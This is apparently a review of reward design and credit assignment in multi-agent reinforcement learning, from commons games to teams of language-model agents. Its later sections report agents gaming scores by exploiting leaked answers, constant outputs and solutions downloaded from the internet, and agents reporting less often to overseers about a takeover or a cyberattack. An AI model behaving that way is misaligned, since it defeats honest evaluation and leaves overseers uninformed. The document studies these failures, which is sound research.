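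In their main example, a cooperator pays $c$ to give another player $b$. The institution spends $\theta$ on each cooperator, of which $a\theta$ arrives, so that $a$ below 1 means that some of the money is lost on the way. In a population of $N$, cooperating earns more than defecting once

$$a\theta > c + \frac{b}{N-1},$$

and each cooperator then adds $b - c - (1-a)\theta$ to social welfare. With $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and 100 players, the smallest reward that makes cooperation pay has these effects:

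| Share of the reward that arrives | Smallest reward needed | Welfare added by each cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 2.04 | −0.02 |
| 40% | 2.55 | −0.53 |

When half the money is lost, an institution that seeks the cheapest way to get cooperation pays 2.04 per cooperator and leaves the population slightly worse off than if nobody had cooperated, so it would do better to spend nothing. If the reward is worth more to the recipient than it costs ($a > 1$), welfare rises without limit as the institution spends more, so the cheapest reward again fails to maximise welfare. However, no real institution can keep multiplying money this way forever.

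The 2025 work's simulations on a 100 by 100 grid also included settings where nearly everyone cooperated but the reward with the lowest total cost did not give the highest welfare. But when all the money arrived and players strongly favoured successful strategies, the same reward was best for both welfare and cooperation, and was locally the cheapest.

The exact optimum deserves less trust than the general point because Nguyen and colleagues sum welfare only over the steps in which the population still contains both cooperators and defectors. The total therefore also rises when the population takes longer to settle, and it leaves out everything that happens once all players cooperate. With 100 players, no money lost and very strong copying of success, a reward clearly above the threshold scores about 40% less than one exactly at the threshold because the population settles sooner, even though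 each cooperator still adds the same amount.

This also affects their comparison of rewards with punishments. A punishment reduces welfare twice, since it costs the institution money and lowers the defector's payoff, and they find that rewards usually do better. With 100 players and equally efficient rewards and punishments, rewards do better as long as at least about 9% of the money reaches the players. But once everyone cooperates, an institution can stop spending on punishments, whereas it has to keep paying rewards. Their total doesn't count this saving, which is the main attraction of punishment.

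### Payments that leave nobody worse off

Agents who can leave a scheme will do so if it makes them worse off. Economists call a scheme individually rational if every participant ends up at least as well off as without it. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) works out when payments can achieve this with a balanced budget. The regulator only moves money between agents, so the payments always add up to zero.

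If the payments add up to zero, the agents' total after payments equals their total before payments. Nobody can be worse off than at the old equilibrium unless the total has fallen or the money is badly divided. The total payoff at the new outcome must therefore be at least as high as at the old one. If it is, the payments that leave nobody worse off are exactly those of the form

$$y_i = f_i^{\text{old}} - f_i^{\text{new}} + \eta_i\,(\text{total}^{\text{new}} - \text{total}^{\text{old}}), \qquad \eta_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \eta_i = 1,$$

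where $f_i$ is agent $i$'s own payoff before payments. Each agent gets its old payoff back plus a share $\eta_i$ of the gain.

On the road, suppose nine agents were driving and five of them still do. The total rises from 9 to 25, and equal shares of the gain are 1.33 each:

| Agents | Old payoff | New payoff before payments | Payment | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 who keep driving | 1 | 5 | −2.67 | 2.33 |
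| 4 who stop driving | 1 | 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 3 who stay at home | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

These amounts determine who gains, but because they are fixed, they don't give anyone a reason to stop driving. The scheme also needs a part that changes with the agents' actions, like the toll. Yan and colleagues combine both parts in their payments for games where actions are continuous quantities, such as a firm's output.

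They also want the outcome to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would help one agent without hurting another. With three or more agents, a regulator can reach the highest score of any outcome that doesn't lower the total payoff. Two agents are harder, because whatever one receives, the other pays, so a payment that corrects one agent's incentives also changes how its action affects the other. The total payoff then has to be level with respect to at least one agent's action. Yan and colleagues give an example with payoffs

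$$f_1 = -(x_1 - 4)^2 - x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2, \qquad f_2 = -(x_2 - 4)^2 - 2x_1x_2,$$

and a regulator who gives agent 1 twice the weight of agent 2. The best weighted average is 3.2, at $x_1 = 5.6$ and $x_2 = 3.2$. It would raise the total payoff, but the regulator can't reach it with balanced payments. The best it can do is 2, at $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 2$.

A regulator that favours one agent strongly enough can leave every agent, including the favoured one, with exactly its original payoff. Yan and colleagues call this the agent priority paradox. It happens when the regulator pushes the group towards outcomes that suit the favoured agent until the total payoff falls to its original level, leaving no gain to share. The paradox depends on calculating the weighted score from payoffs before payments. If the regulator used payoffs after payments, it could maximise the total and give the favoured agent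 most of the gain.

The guarantee applies to the final outcome, so some agents may lose before reaching it. The regulator must also know what each agent earned before, which again raises mechanism design's problem of private information. Yan and colleagues note that in some games where agents have private information, no scheme can combine these goals. In the road example, a driver who falsely claimed an old payoff of 3 instead of 1 would receive about 1.8 more, at the expense of the other eleven drivers.

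## Learning the reward from judgments of whole episodes

The methods so far require a designer to choose how each agent's reward depends on the group, whether through a difference reward, a penalty for inequality or a toll. With a reward model, the designer only has to judge which of two episodes went better, and a network then learns rewards for individual actions that fit those judgments. Caftory and colleagues apply this idea to the commons game in a method called Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP).

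### One score for thousands of actions

Some group scores are not final until the episode ends. Equality, for example, depends on how much each agent ate over the whole episode. With five agents and 1,000 steps, a single number is then the only feedback for 5,000 actions. If every action receives that number as its reward, an agent that stripped a patch gets as much credit as one that left it alone.

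The designer has to divide the credit both over time and among the agents. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by giving agent $i$ at step $t$ a share of the final score $R$:

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_t\; R.$$

The hard part of dividing an episode's score among steps and agents is finding the weights. For example, if the score is 100, a step has 2% of the weight, and an agent has half of that step's credit, the agent gets a reward of 1 for that step.

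A reward model learns from comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare. A network $\hat r$ learns to give rewards that add up to more in the clips that people picked. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the summed rewards of two clips or episodes, the Bradley–Terry formula turns them into the probability that $x$ is the better one:

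$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_x - s_y)}}.$$

Sums of 3 and 2 give a probability of $20.1/(20.1 + 7.4) = 0.73$. The probability depends only on the gap between the sums, as with the ratings of two chess players, so sums of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Training raises the predicted probability that the better episode is better. Suppose the network starts with a reward of 0.5 for eating an apple in a full patch and 0 for eating a lone apple. In episode $x$, the group ate six apples in full patches and one lone apple, for a total reward of 3. In episode $y$, it ate four apples in full patches and two lone apples, for a total of 2. These totals give $x$ a probability of 0.73 of being the better episode. Because $x$ had the larger harvest, 7 apples to 6, the target is 1 and the prediction is 0.27 too low.

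Each reward changes in proportion to this error and to how much more often the action occurred in the better episode. With a step size of 0.1, the reward for an apple in a full patch rises by $0.1 \times 0.27 \times 2$, to about 0.55. The reward for a lone apple falls by $0.1 \times 0.27 \times 1$, to about −0.03, and the probability rises to 0.76. The reward for eating lone apples fell because it was more common in the worse episode, so nobody had to specify that it was harmful.

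### How MARP trains a group

MARP repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Five agents, each with its own policy, play an episode of the commons game.
2. A program scores the whole episode with a social metric, such as efficiency, and stores it in a buffer that holds up to 5,000 episodes.
3. Each agent improves its policy with PPO, using $\hat r(o_i, a_i)$, the network's prediction from the agent's own view and action, as its reward.
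4. The network trains on pairs of stored episodes, with the higher-scoring one as the winner.

All five agents share one reward network. They never see the metric, and the game's own reward of 1 per apple plays no direct part in their training. The network minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \delta_{xy}\,\big[\mu \ln P(x \succ y) + (1 - \mu)\ln P(y \succ x)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if $x$ won and 0 if $y$ did. The weight $\delta_{xy}$ grows with the difference between the two scores. A pair whose difference is one standard deviation above average counts about 2.7 times as much as an average pair, so clear wins have more influence than narrow ones.

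Caftory and colleagues tried two versions of the comparison. In the joint-episode version, the network's predictions for all the agents in an episode are added up, and the network is trained to make the sum higher for the better episode. The local-trajectory version compares what one agent saw and did in one episode with the same record for an agent in the other. The label still comes from the whole group's score, so if four agents held back and the fifth ate greedily, the greedy agent's record is labelled as the better one whenever its group scored higher.

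### Escaping the collapse

Caftory and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents on the game's own reward. The DQN agents eventually recovered from over-harvesting, as Perolat and colleagues' agents had, but the PPO agents never did. Caftory and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's lack of stored experience, since its agents collected 512 steps, trained on them twice and discarded them. Reduced exploration may also have contributed. Perolat and colleagues' agents recovered when they discovered a use for the beam, but the PPO agents' bonus for varied actions fell from 0.1 to 0.01 during training, so they may have stopped trying the beam before it became useful. Training PPO with stored experience, or with a constant bonus, would help to separate the two explanations.

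MARP's agents also used PPO, but under both versions they escaped the collapse and settled into stable cooperation. This may be partly because the reward network's buffer still contained episodes from before the collapse, so the network could keep comparing good harvests with bad ones. Neither version was consistently better on the social metrics, averaged over five runs.

When the goal was efficiency alone, equality fell steadily under the local-trajectory version. The researchers then trained for the product of efficiency and equality. The group over-harvested even more at first, but both versions ended with high equality. Combining efficiency with peace or sustainability also improved the added metric, and none of the combinations reduced efficiency.

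### What the network learned to reward

To see what the reward network had learned, Caftory and colleagues compared its predictions for eating no apple, eating a lone apple and eating an apple with others on all four sides. The joint-episode network predicted a lower reward for eating the lone apple, so it had learned the danger of emptying a patch without being programmed to. In a similar test, the local-trajectory network's predictions did not differ significantly between the situations.

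The agents escaped the collapse under both versions, so tying the reward for apples to their scarcity can't be the whole explanation. Untrained agents out-harvest skilled, greedy ones in this game, so a reward could help merely by making agents less efficient harvesters. Training the network on randomly shuffled labels would test this, but Caftory and colleagues do not report such a control. However, changing the goal moved the metrics in the intended direction, which a meaningless reward would be unlikely to do. This is some evidence that the reward did more than make agents less efficient.

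The comparisons are also consistent with more than one set of rewards. In *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) prove that with enough comparisons of the right kind, a learned reward has the same total over each episode as the true reward, up to a constant. They also prove that all rewards with totals that match in this way have the same best joint policies. This is reassuring for a team that maximises the total together, but MARP's agents each maximise their own part.

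In the commons game, giving each agent a reward of 1 for every apple it eats produces totals that equal the harvest, so this reward ranks every pair of episodes correctly by efficiency. In the example above, it gives sums of 7 and 6 and the same probability of 0.73. Yet the PPO agents collapsed under this reward. A joint-episode network could have learned it and made no mistakes on the comparisons. The network learned something more useful, but this must be partly due to how training went, and another run or another game might not go the same way. Caftory and colleagues don't claim to recover a correct or unique division of credit.

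Equality raises a different problem, because the value of an apple depends on who eats it. Suppose two agents have eaten 3 apples and 1 apple. The next apple raises the total times equality by 1.5 if the poorer agent eats it, but by only 0.5 if the richer one does. The network's input is only an agent's current view and action, which may not show who is ahead. Caftory and colleagues conclude that the network learned a group-level notion of equality. It may instead have learned to reward behaviour that tends to go with equal harvests, which may be enough when all five agents are much alike.

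The agents share a reward network and tend to develop similar policies, so the label each one inherits from the whole episode is often roughly right. But in Clean Up, where some agents clean while others eat, a free rider in a productive group would get the same label as the agents doing the work. It is also hard to assign credit to rare actions with large effects, such as eating the last apple in a patch, which takes one step out of thousands.

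### The missing baselines

Caftory and colleagues compared MARP only with PPO and a single run of DQN, both trained with each agent's own apples as its reward. They did not test a team reward, a difference reward or inequity aversion, so their results show that MARP can beat a reward known to fail, but not that it beats these simpler remedies.

A team reward would have been a serious competitor. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents in related games and varied how much each agent's reward counted another agent's gains relative to its own. The average returns were:

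| Weight on another agent's reward | Commons game, open map | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 1,310 |
| 1 (team reward) | 420 | 970 |

PPO can therefore avoid over-harvesting without a reward model. On the open map, the team reward raised the return more than sixfold. In Clean Up, it earned only slightly more than half the return of the best weight. Guo and colleagues attribute this shortfall to credit assignment. The setups differ too much to compare these returns with MARP's.

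A designer who has a formula for the metric could also calculate it after every step and give all agents the change as a team reward. These changes add up to the final score minus its starting value. For total times equality, they would be the 1.5 and 0.5 from the example with two agents. This reward would still be noisy, but agents would receive it throughout the episode instead of only at the end. A reward model is more clearly useful when no such formula exists and people have to judge the episodes, a case that Caftory and colleagues have not tested.

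Bui and colleagues offer some evidence that comparisons can help even when a numerical score is available. They trained teams for StarCraft battles with a score that arrived only at the end, using several methods. The percentages of battles won, averaged over five runs, were:

| How the agents learned | Protoss, 5 against 5 | Terran, 5 against 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From the final score itself | 0 | 32 |
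| From rewards fitted to the final score | 27 | 38 |
| From comparisons based on the final score | 44 | 47 |
| From comparisons by a language model | 48 | 56 |

The language model read summaries of each battle, so it could consider how well the units had worked together as well as who won. The comparison method also gave each agent its own part of the learned reward, which improved results in separate tests, so the improvement didn't come only from the comparisons. All the agents in these battles have the same goal, so the results don't show how well the method would work in a social dilemma.

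### Rewards learned for resilience

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) also learned rewards from ranked behaviour in a commons game. Their goal was resilience, the group's ability to keep doing well when something goes wrong. They measured it by comparing a disrupted episode with an undisrupted one on each agent's consumption, the apples left, inequality and the time agents waited between apples.

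They combined the indicator scores with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply when any one score is low. If three indicators score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.7, but the harmonic mean is 0.3.

The researchers ranked 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random on an 8 by 8 grid with 16 apples. The method can learn from random behaviour because it only needs some episodes to be better than others. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) had already shown that simulated robots trained on ranked, imperfect examples could perform much better than those examples.

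Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried the Bradley–Terry formula and a method that requires only that the better episode's sum be higher by a set margin. With sums of 3 and 2 and a margin of 1, the margin method makes no further change, while Bradley–Terry keeps widening the gap. They also tried three kinds of reward function, including a neural network that took the whole grid as input. The best configuration used the margin method and six features the researchers chose, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one. It also rewarded each agent for its own consumption.

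Agents rewarded only for resilience were sometimes so cautious that they preserved the apples but ate few of them. They scored well on resilience without doing what the researchers wanted, which is a simple case of reward hacking. The researchers therefore also considered consumption, last-apple events and variability when they chose the best configuration.

They then tested it in 500 longer episodes with three disruptions: a loss of apples, slower regrowth and a period when one agent moved at random. The agents ate the last apple in only 13.2% of episodes. They ate more in total than with plain PPO or QMIX (which trains agents together through a combined estimate of their value), and the apples lasted longer. Resilience was significantly higher than with PPO, but not significantly higher than with QMIX.

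In a larger world with four agents, the group ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 under plain PPO. The average resilience score was again higher (0.89 compared with 0.81), but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that the method prevents collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises the resilience score, which was used to rank the training episodes.

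This work gives some independent support to the idea behind MARP, but its method depends more on the designer, because the six features already contain much knowledge about the game and training only has to weight them. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think that 500 episodes were too few for the functions that took the full grid as input. MARP's network learned from the agents' limited views and could keep comparing new episodes as the agents' behaviour changed. Neither study compared its learned rewards with difference rewards or inequity aversion.

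### Who judges the episodes

Most earlier work that used comparisons to train groups of agents aimed at doing a given task well. In *Decoding Global Preferences*, Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) learned rewards for cooperative tasks and checked that they resembled rewards written by experts. That check suits tasks whose expert reward is sound, but in the commons game, a network that recovered the built-in reward exactly would bring back the collapse. *O-MAPL* (2025) trains policies directly on stored comparisons, made by rules or language models, without an explicit reward model.

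People may find it hard to judge a whole group at once. Kang et al. (2024), in *DPM*, therefore supplement comparisons of whole episodes with comparisons of individual agents' contributions, and get them from language models. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, object that ranking teammates against each other makes little sense when they have different roles, as attackers and defenders do. They give each agent its own judge, who compares only that agent's behaviour in different episodes. The method trains one reward model per agent and adds up their predictions to get the team's reward. In tests that included a simulated phone production line, it did about as well as training on the true reward.

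Mu and colleagues also prove that the result is a Nash equilibrium for the true group reward, but only under strong assumptions. One is that a judge prefers an agent's new behaviour exactly when it raises the group's expected return, which is the condition for a factored reward. The judge must therefore already know how each agent affects the group, which MARP relies on its network to work out. In the commons game, a judge would have to see that an agent had helped the others by eating less.

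Human judges make mistakes, unlike the formula that ranked episodes for MARP, and *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to evidence that methods can behave differently with real people than with simulated judges. Occasional random errors need not change which episode the network ranks higher. If judges pick the worse of two episodes 20% of the time, a well-fitted network gives the better one a 0.8 probability of being preferred, which still puts its score about 1.4 above the other's. Errors that all go the same way are more harmful. If judges notice every shot from the beam but overlook a slowly shrinking stock of apples, the network will learn to reward agents for not firing, even as the apples run out.

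## Training teams of language models on one shared reward

Most of the agents described so far were small networks that learned a single game from scratch. Developers now use the same methods on teams of language models, which can write programs, search the web and send each other messages. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens. A long task can take millions of them, but the score often depends only on the finished work. MARP trains a separate network to turn such a score into rewards for single actions. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) skips this step and gives the same credit to every token that any member of the team writes. Its teams still improved.

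### The same credit for every token

One model with 120 billion parameters plays all the roles. It starts each task as a CEO agent, which plans the work, hires up to eight specialists and writes a job description for each. The specialists therefore differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen and done. The agents share files and a message board, and any of them can read a teammate's full record, including its reasoning.

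The researchers first trained the model to imitate 38,374 examples from another language model. Reinforcement learning followed, in 147 environments that ranged from rebuilding software to proving theorems and betting on sports. If agent $k$ collects a reward of $r_{i,k,t}$ at token $t$ of attempt $i$, the team's score for that attempt is the sum over all agents and tokens:

$$R_i = \sum_k \sum_t r_{i,k,t}.$$

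The model makes 16 attempts at each task. For most tasks, the credit for attempt $i$, known as its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 scores. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. With only four attempts, scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In the best attempt, a specialist that wrote most of the program and one that repeated a teammate's work would both get 1.34. Subtracting the mean allows for the difficulty of the task, but not for how well the teammates did.

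A shared score doesn't by itself favour teamwork, because one agent that finishes in ten hours gets the same score as a team that finishes in three. Zarov and colleagues therefore stop each attempt at a time limit and count the reward collected so far. Suppose one agent can make a program pass 10 tests an hour. With a limit of two hours, it reaches 20. Three specialists that spend half an hour planning, then manage 8 tests an hour each, together reach 36. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training. The method works only for tasks where unfinished work has a meaningful score, and a team that already finishes before the limit gains nothing by being faster.

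The reward also includes a penalty for hiring too few specialists. Each attempt has a hiring budget $b$ between 0 and 8, and a chief that hires $h$ specialists loses $w(b - h)$, where the weight $w$ depends on the environment. The penalty makes the model practise teamwork, but it also means a large team is not evidence that the task needed one. In tests of mathematical proofs, the score was 45.2% with up to four hires and 39.0% with up to eight, so such a penalty can push the chief towards too big a team.

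### Teams and single agents with equal tokens

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers single agents as well as teams with up to two, four or eight hires, so it does not measure how much teamwork contributed. After training, the team with up to eight hires beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher.

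A team also writes several times as many tokens as a single agent, which could explain the gain. Zarov and colleagues therefore added two controls. In one, a single agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the other, eight agents worked separately, and the same model then picked one of their answers. Four of the benchmarks show how much the results varied:

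| Benchmark | One agent | Team with up to 8 hires | One agent, equal tokens | Best pick of 8 separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Finding facts on the web | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, the single agent given as many tokens as the team achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. The eight separate agents came within a point of the team on average. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from more computation, and a smaller part came from working together.

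The team's clearer advantage was speed. The single agent with equal tokens took about three times as long to reach similar scores, and the separate agents took about 1.8 times as long. These times are calculated with fixed reading and writing speeds, which excludes delays from busy servers. A gain in speed is roughly what a designer should expect from the time limit, since it is the part of the training that favours parallel work.

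Zarov and colleagues did not have enough computing power to run an important control, in which the same model would be trained alone on the same tasks with an equal training budget. Much of the rise from 46.3% to 51.8% could therefore be due to the tasks rather than the shared reward.

### Leads and reviewers

The reward had no term for management or checking, yet both increased during training. In the environments where teams built software, specialists titled "lead engineer" rose from about 1% of hires in the first 80 steps to 11% by the end. These leads did little managing. They made twice as many calls to production tools as other specialists did, and only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Their teammates read a lead's record 15 times as often as another specialist's. The lead wrote the core of the program, and the others tested it, extended it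 and read the lead's record to keep up with it.

The share of attempts with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. In one proof task, an agent relied on the claim that any colouring of the numbers 1 to 5 with two colours gives two different numbers and their sum the same colour. A reviewer refuted it by colouring 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue. The team submitted a different proof and got full marks. But some reviews were wrong, and in a chemistry task the author had to correct the reviewer.

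The shared reward may have had less to do with these roles than it appears from the numbers. The system imposed a chief from the start, so the experiment can't show that a group of equals would create one. As Zarov and colleagues acknowledge, the model's earlier training also included a great deal of human writing about lead engineers and code review. Reinforcement learning made these roles more common, which suggests that they were associated with higher scores, but the researchers did not test whether adding a lead or a reviewer raises a team's score.

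Scores were also highest at intermediate levels of coordination. Small teams did best when they spent 5–15% of their time coordinating, and larger teams did best at 15–20%. Attempts with almost no coordination scored below average, as did those where it took more than 40% of agents' time. Harder problems may require more coordination, so this doesn't prove that the teams that coordinated most would have done better with less.

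### Agents that keep information to themselves

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s$^3$*, removed the chief. Their teams consist of identical agents with no assigned roles, which decide for themselves when to send and read messages. If $S$ is 1 when at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, the team reward is

$$R = S\,(1 - 0.25\,c),$$

where $c$ is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. Every token again gets the same credit within an attempt. Jha and colleagues count the team's best outcome instead of a sum over agents, because a sum could make a larger team worth more merely for being larger.

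In the first task, each of four agents holds a private number, and at least one agent has to submit all four in order. Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, success fell to 13%. Under that individual reward, sending a number helps only the other agents, as in a public goods game where the contributor gets nothing back. More and more agents waited for their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent theirs at all. With the shared reward, about 80% of teams settled on a routine in which each agent announced its number once. No leader emerged in this task, which hardly needed one.

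In the second task, agents search separate copies of the same maze, and the team succeeds when any agent finds the exit. Individual rewards did about as well as the shared one. Jha and colleagues attribute this to reports from teammates, which help each agent find the exit itself. This explains why agents read messages, but it explains less well why they send them, since only the first agent to get out earned the individual reward. Agents may have kept sending messages because they had begun by imitating demonstrations in which explorers shared what they found.

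Jha and colleagues ran the control that *Avalon-M1* lacks. They trained single agents on the maze with an equal budget and then ran several of them separately. A team of six beat six such agents by about seven percentage points, but a team of four had an advantage too small to be statistically reliable. Training on a shared reward can therefore produce teamwork that improves results more than extra attempts do, at least in a simple task. The models were tiny by current standards, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and each condition had only one training run.

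### Cooperation outside the training tasks

A shared reward removes the conflict between agents during training, but the model may later face situations where the conflict returns. Zarov and colleagues tested this at ten points between steps 50 and 200, with groups of agents in games not used in training.

In a public goods game without punishment, agents contributed about half of their units at training step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half at step 200. Training made no lasting difference to the average contribution, but cooperation became less stable within a game. Nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs from step 150 onwards, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout.

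The decline was steadier in the stag hunt. Eight agents each choose between a hare, which guarantees 4 tokens, and a stag, which pays more but only if at least six of them choose it. The share that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56%. An agent that chooses the stag needs five of the other seven to join it, and if each does so with a probability of 0.56, that happens only about a third of the time. So once some agents switch to the hare, it makes sense for the rest to switch too.

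Leibo and colleagues would call this fear rather than greed. That reading fits the agents' written reasoning, in which they mentioned the safety of the hare more often as training went on, while openly selfish reasoning did not increase. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation lasted where it was enforced or benefited the agents within the episode, and declined where it depended on trust. One possible reason is that agents sharing a single score never have to learn when to trust a partner whose interests differ from their own.

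Results were better in other games. In a shared fishery, the agents kept their catches close to the sustainable quota at every stage, and the stock never collapsed. But they had been told the quota, whereas the agents in the commons game had to discover how apples regrow. In a contest between two teams, the share of tokens that agents spent on harming the other side fell from 56% to 10–12%. They mostly kept the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team. A fund that would have benefited both teams never received more than 1%.

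### Refusing harm without reporting it

Zarov and colleagues also placed the agents in three situations where they could do something harmful or report a problem to people. In the first, the agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, their employer wanted engineers to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. None of the 2,400 agents in the first scenario took control, at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage, and no agent joined the attack. The results for reporting were very different:

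| Scenario | What counts as reporting | Step 50 | Lowest level | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | runs with a complaint to an inspector | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Doctored report | engineers who tell the regulator | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |
| Cyberattack | runs with a report to the evaluation team | 77% | 0% | 0% |

At step 190, the agents reported the doctoring of the safety report as often as they had originally, but the rate then fell again, so only the other two declines lasted. The agents mostly still understood the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, they considered alerting the evaluation team in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, even when hardly any of them alerted it, but this share dropped to 70% at step 200.

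Zarov and colleagues hypothesise that the agents reported less to anyone outside the team because nothing in training rewarded them for doing so. This is plausible, since reporting takes time that the team could spend on its score, but it is untested. The researchers plan to test it by training a second copy of the model with a reward for justified reports. Another test would be to train a single agent on the same tasks. If its reporting also declined, the shared reward would not be the cause. The researchers point to earlier work in which single agents also reported less often when their tasks were more complex or they had other options.

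The tests began at step 50, so the comparison does not include the model before reinforcement learning. But with 30 runs at each stage, a fall from every run to almost none is too large to be chance. A designer who checked only whether the agents refused to do harm would have seen no change.

### Scoring without doing the work

The teams also found many ways to raise their scores without doing the tasks as intended. Some environments revealed the correct answer in an error message or left a finished solution where agents could find it. In others, agents built a program that secretly called an existing tool, or stored the expected outputs instead of computing them. Giving the same answer for every input sometimes earned a high score too. In one task, a program that always printed "error" scored 75% as much as the best legitimate program, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score.

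The researchers fixed such exploits and other faults throughout the training run, making 305 changes across 114 sets of environment code. When they blocked one exploit, agents often found another. In one check, after the researchers had removed the solutions to some programming tasks from the files, agents downloaded the solutions from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. More lasting fixes included generating fresh test cases and making sure that an empty or constant answer scores about zero.

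A single model can learn these exploits too, but a shared advantage can make them harder to unlearn. If one specialist cheats and the score rises, training reinforces the cheat along with its teammates' honest work and the chief's decision to rely on the cheat. A separate risk is that agents pick up cheating from one another.

### Training only the orchestrator

When Moonshot trained its language model Kimi K2.5 to work as a team of agents, it trained only the orchestrator, which divides the task among subagents. The subagents are frozen copies of an earlier version of the model. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that they are frozen because it is unclear how to divide credit among the agents and because training all of them at once is unstable.

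According to the tutorial site Prompting Guide, the orchestrator's reward has three parts, for working in parallel, completing subtasks and getting a good final result. To make parallel work pay, Kimi counts only the steps that determine how long the task takes:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three subagents take 10, 8 and 6, the count is 12. If one subagent does all the work, the count is 26. Adding a fourth subagent that does nothing useful leaves the count at 12, so using more subagents does not earn credit by itself.

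Moonshot reports that teams of up to 100 subagents cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other public disclosure of an industrial system whose orchestrator was trained this way. It also notes that too few details have been published to reproduce the work, so outsiders can't tell how much freezing the subagents helps. Frozen subagents cannot learn to review each other's work or offer help. In *Avalon-M1*, where the specialists did learn, the share of teams in which one of them offered or planned to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

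### Adding a bonus or dividing the credit

The developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept the team's outcome reward but, according to Zarov and colleagues, added a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay. Such a bonus can get agents to start cooperating before cooperation has produced any results. It can also lead them to collaborate when working alone would be better, much as Devlin and Kudenko's plain bonus led their agents to a bad outcome. The penalty in *Avalon-M1* for hiring too few specialists carries the same risk, and it makes the reward less purely about results than its description suggests.

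Other researchers change the credit that each agent receives. *Dr. MAS* (2026) compares an agent's results with that agent's own average and spread, instead of the whole team's. Suppose a solver makes eight attempts and five succeed. It calls a checker in the four hardest attempts, and one of those succeeds. The solver's average is 0.625 and the checker's is 0.25, but the average over all twelve appearances is 0.5. If the checker is measured against 0.5, it gets +0.5 for the success and −0.5 for each of the three failures. These add up to −1, so training discourages most of what it does. If it is measured against its own average, it gets +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure, which add up to zero.

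In the tests, comparing every agent with the team's average made training unstable and slow. Using each agent's own average or spread helped, and using both gave the most stable training and the best final result. However, this method only corrects the comparison, so a checker that did nothing in a successful attempt still gets credit for it.

Counterfactual methods also use a form of difference reward to try to correct that, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* applies the idea to language models. Rerunning the task without each agent would be slow here, because a team of nine would need nine extra runs, each lasting perhaps five hours.

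*Avalon-M1* and *s³* show that teams of four to nine agents can learn useful cooperation without dividing the credit among them. Neither compares its method with one that divides the credit on the same tasks, so doing so might still help. Zarov and colleagues also needed very large batches, growing from 3,200 to 14,400 attempts per update, to get a clear enough signal.

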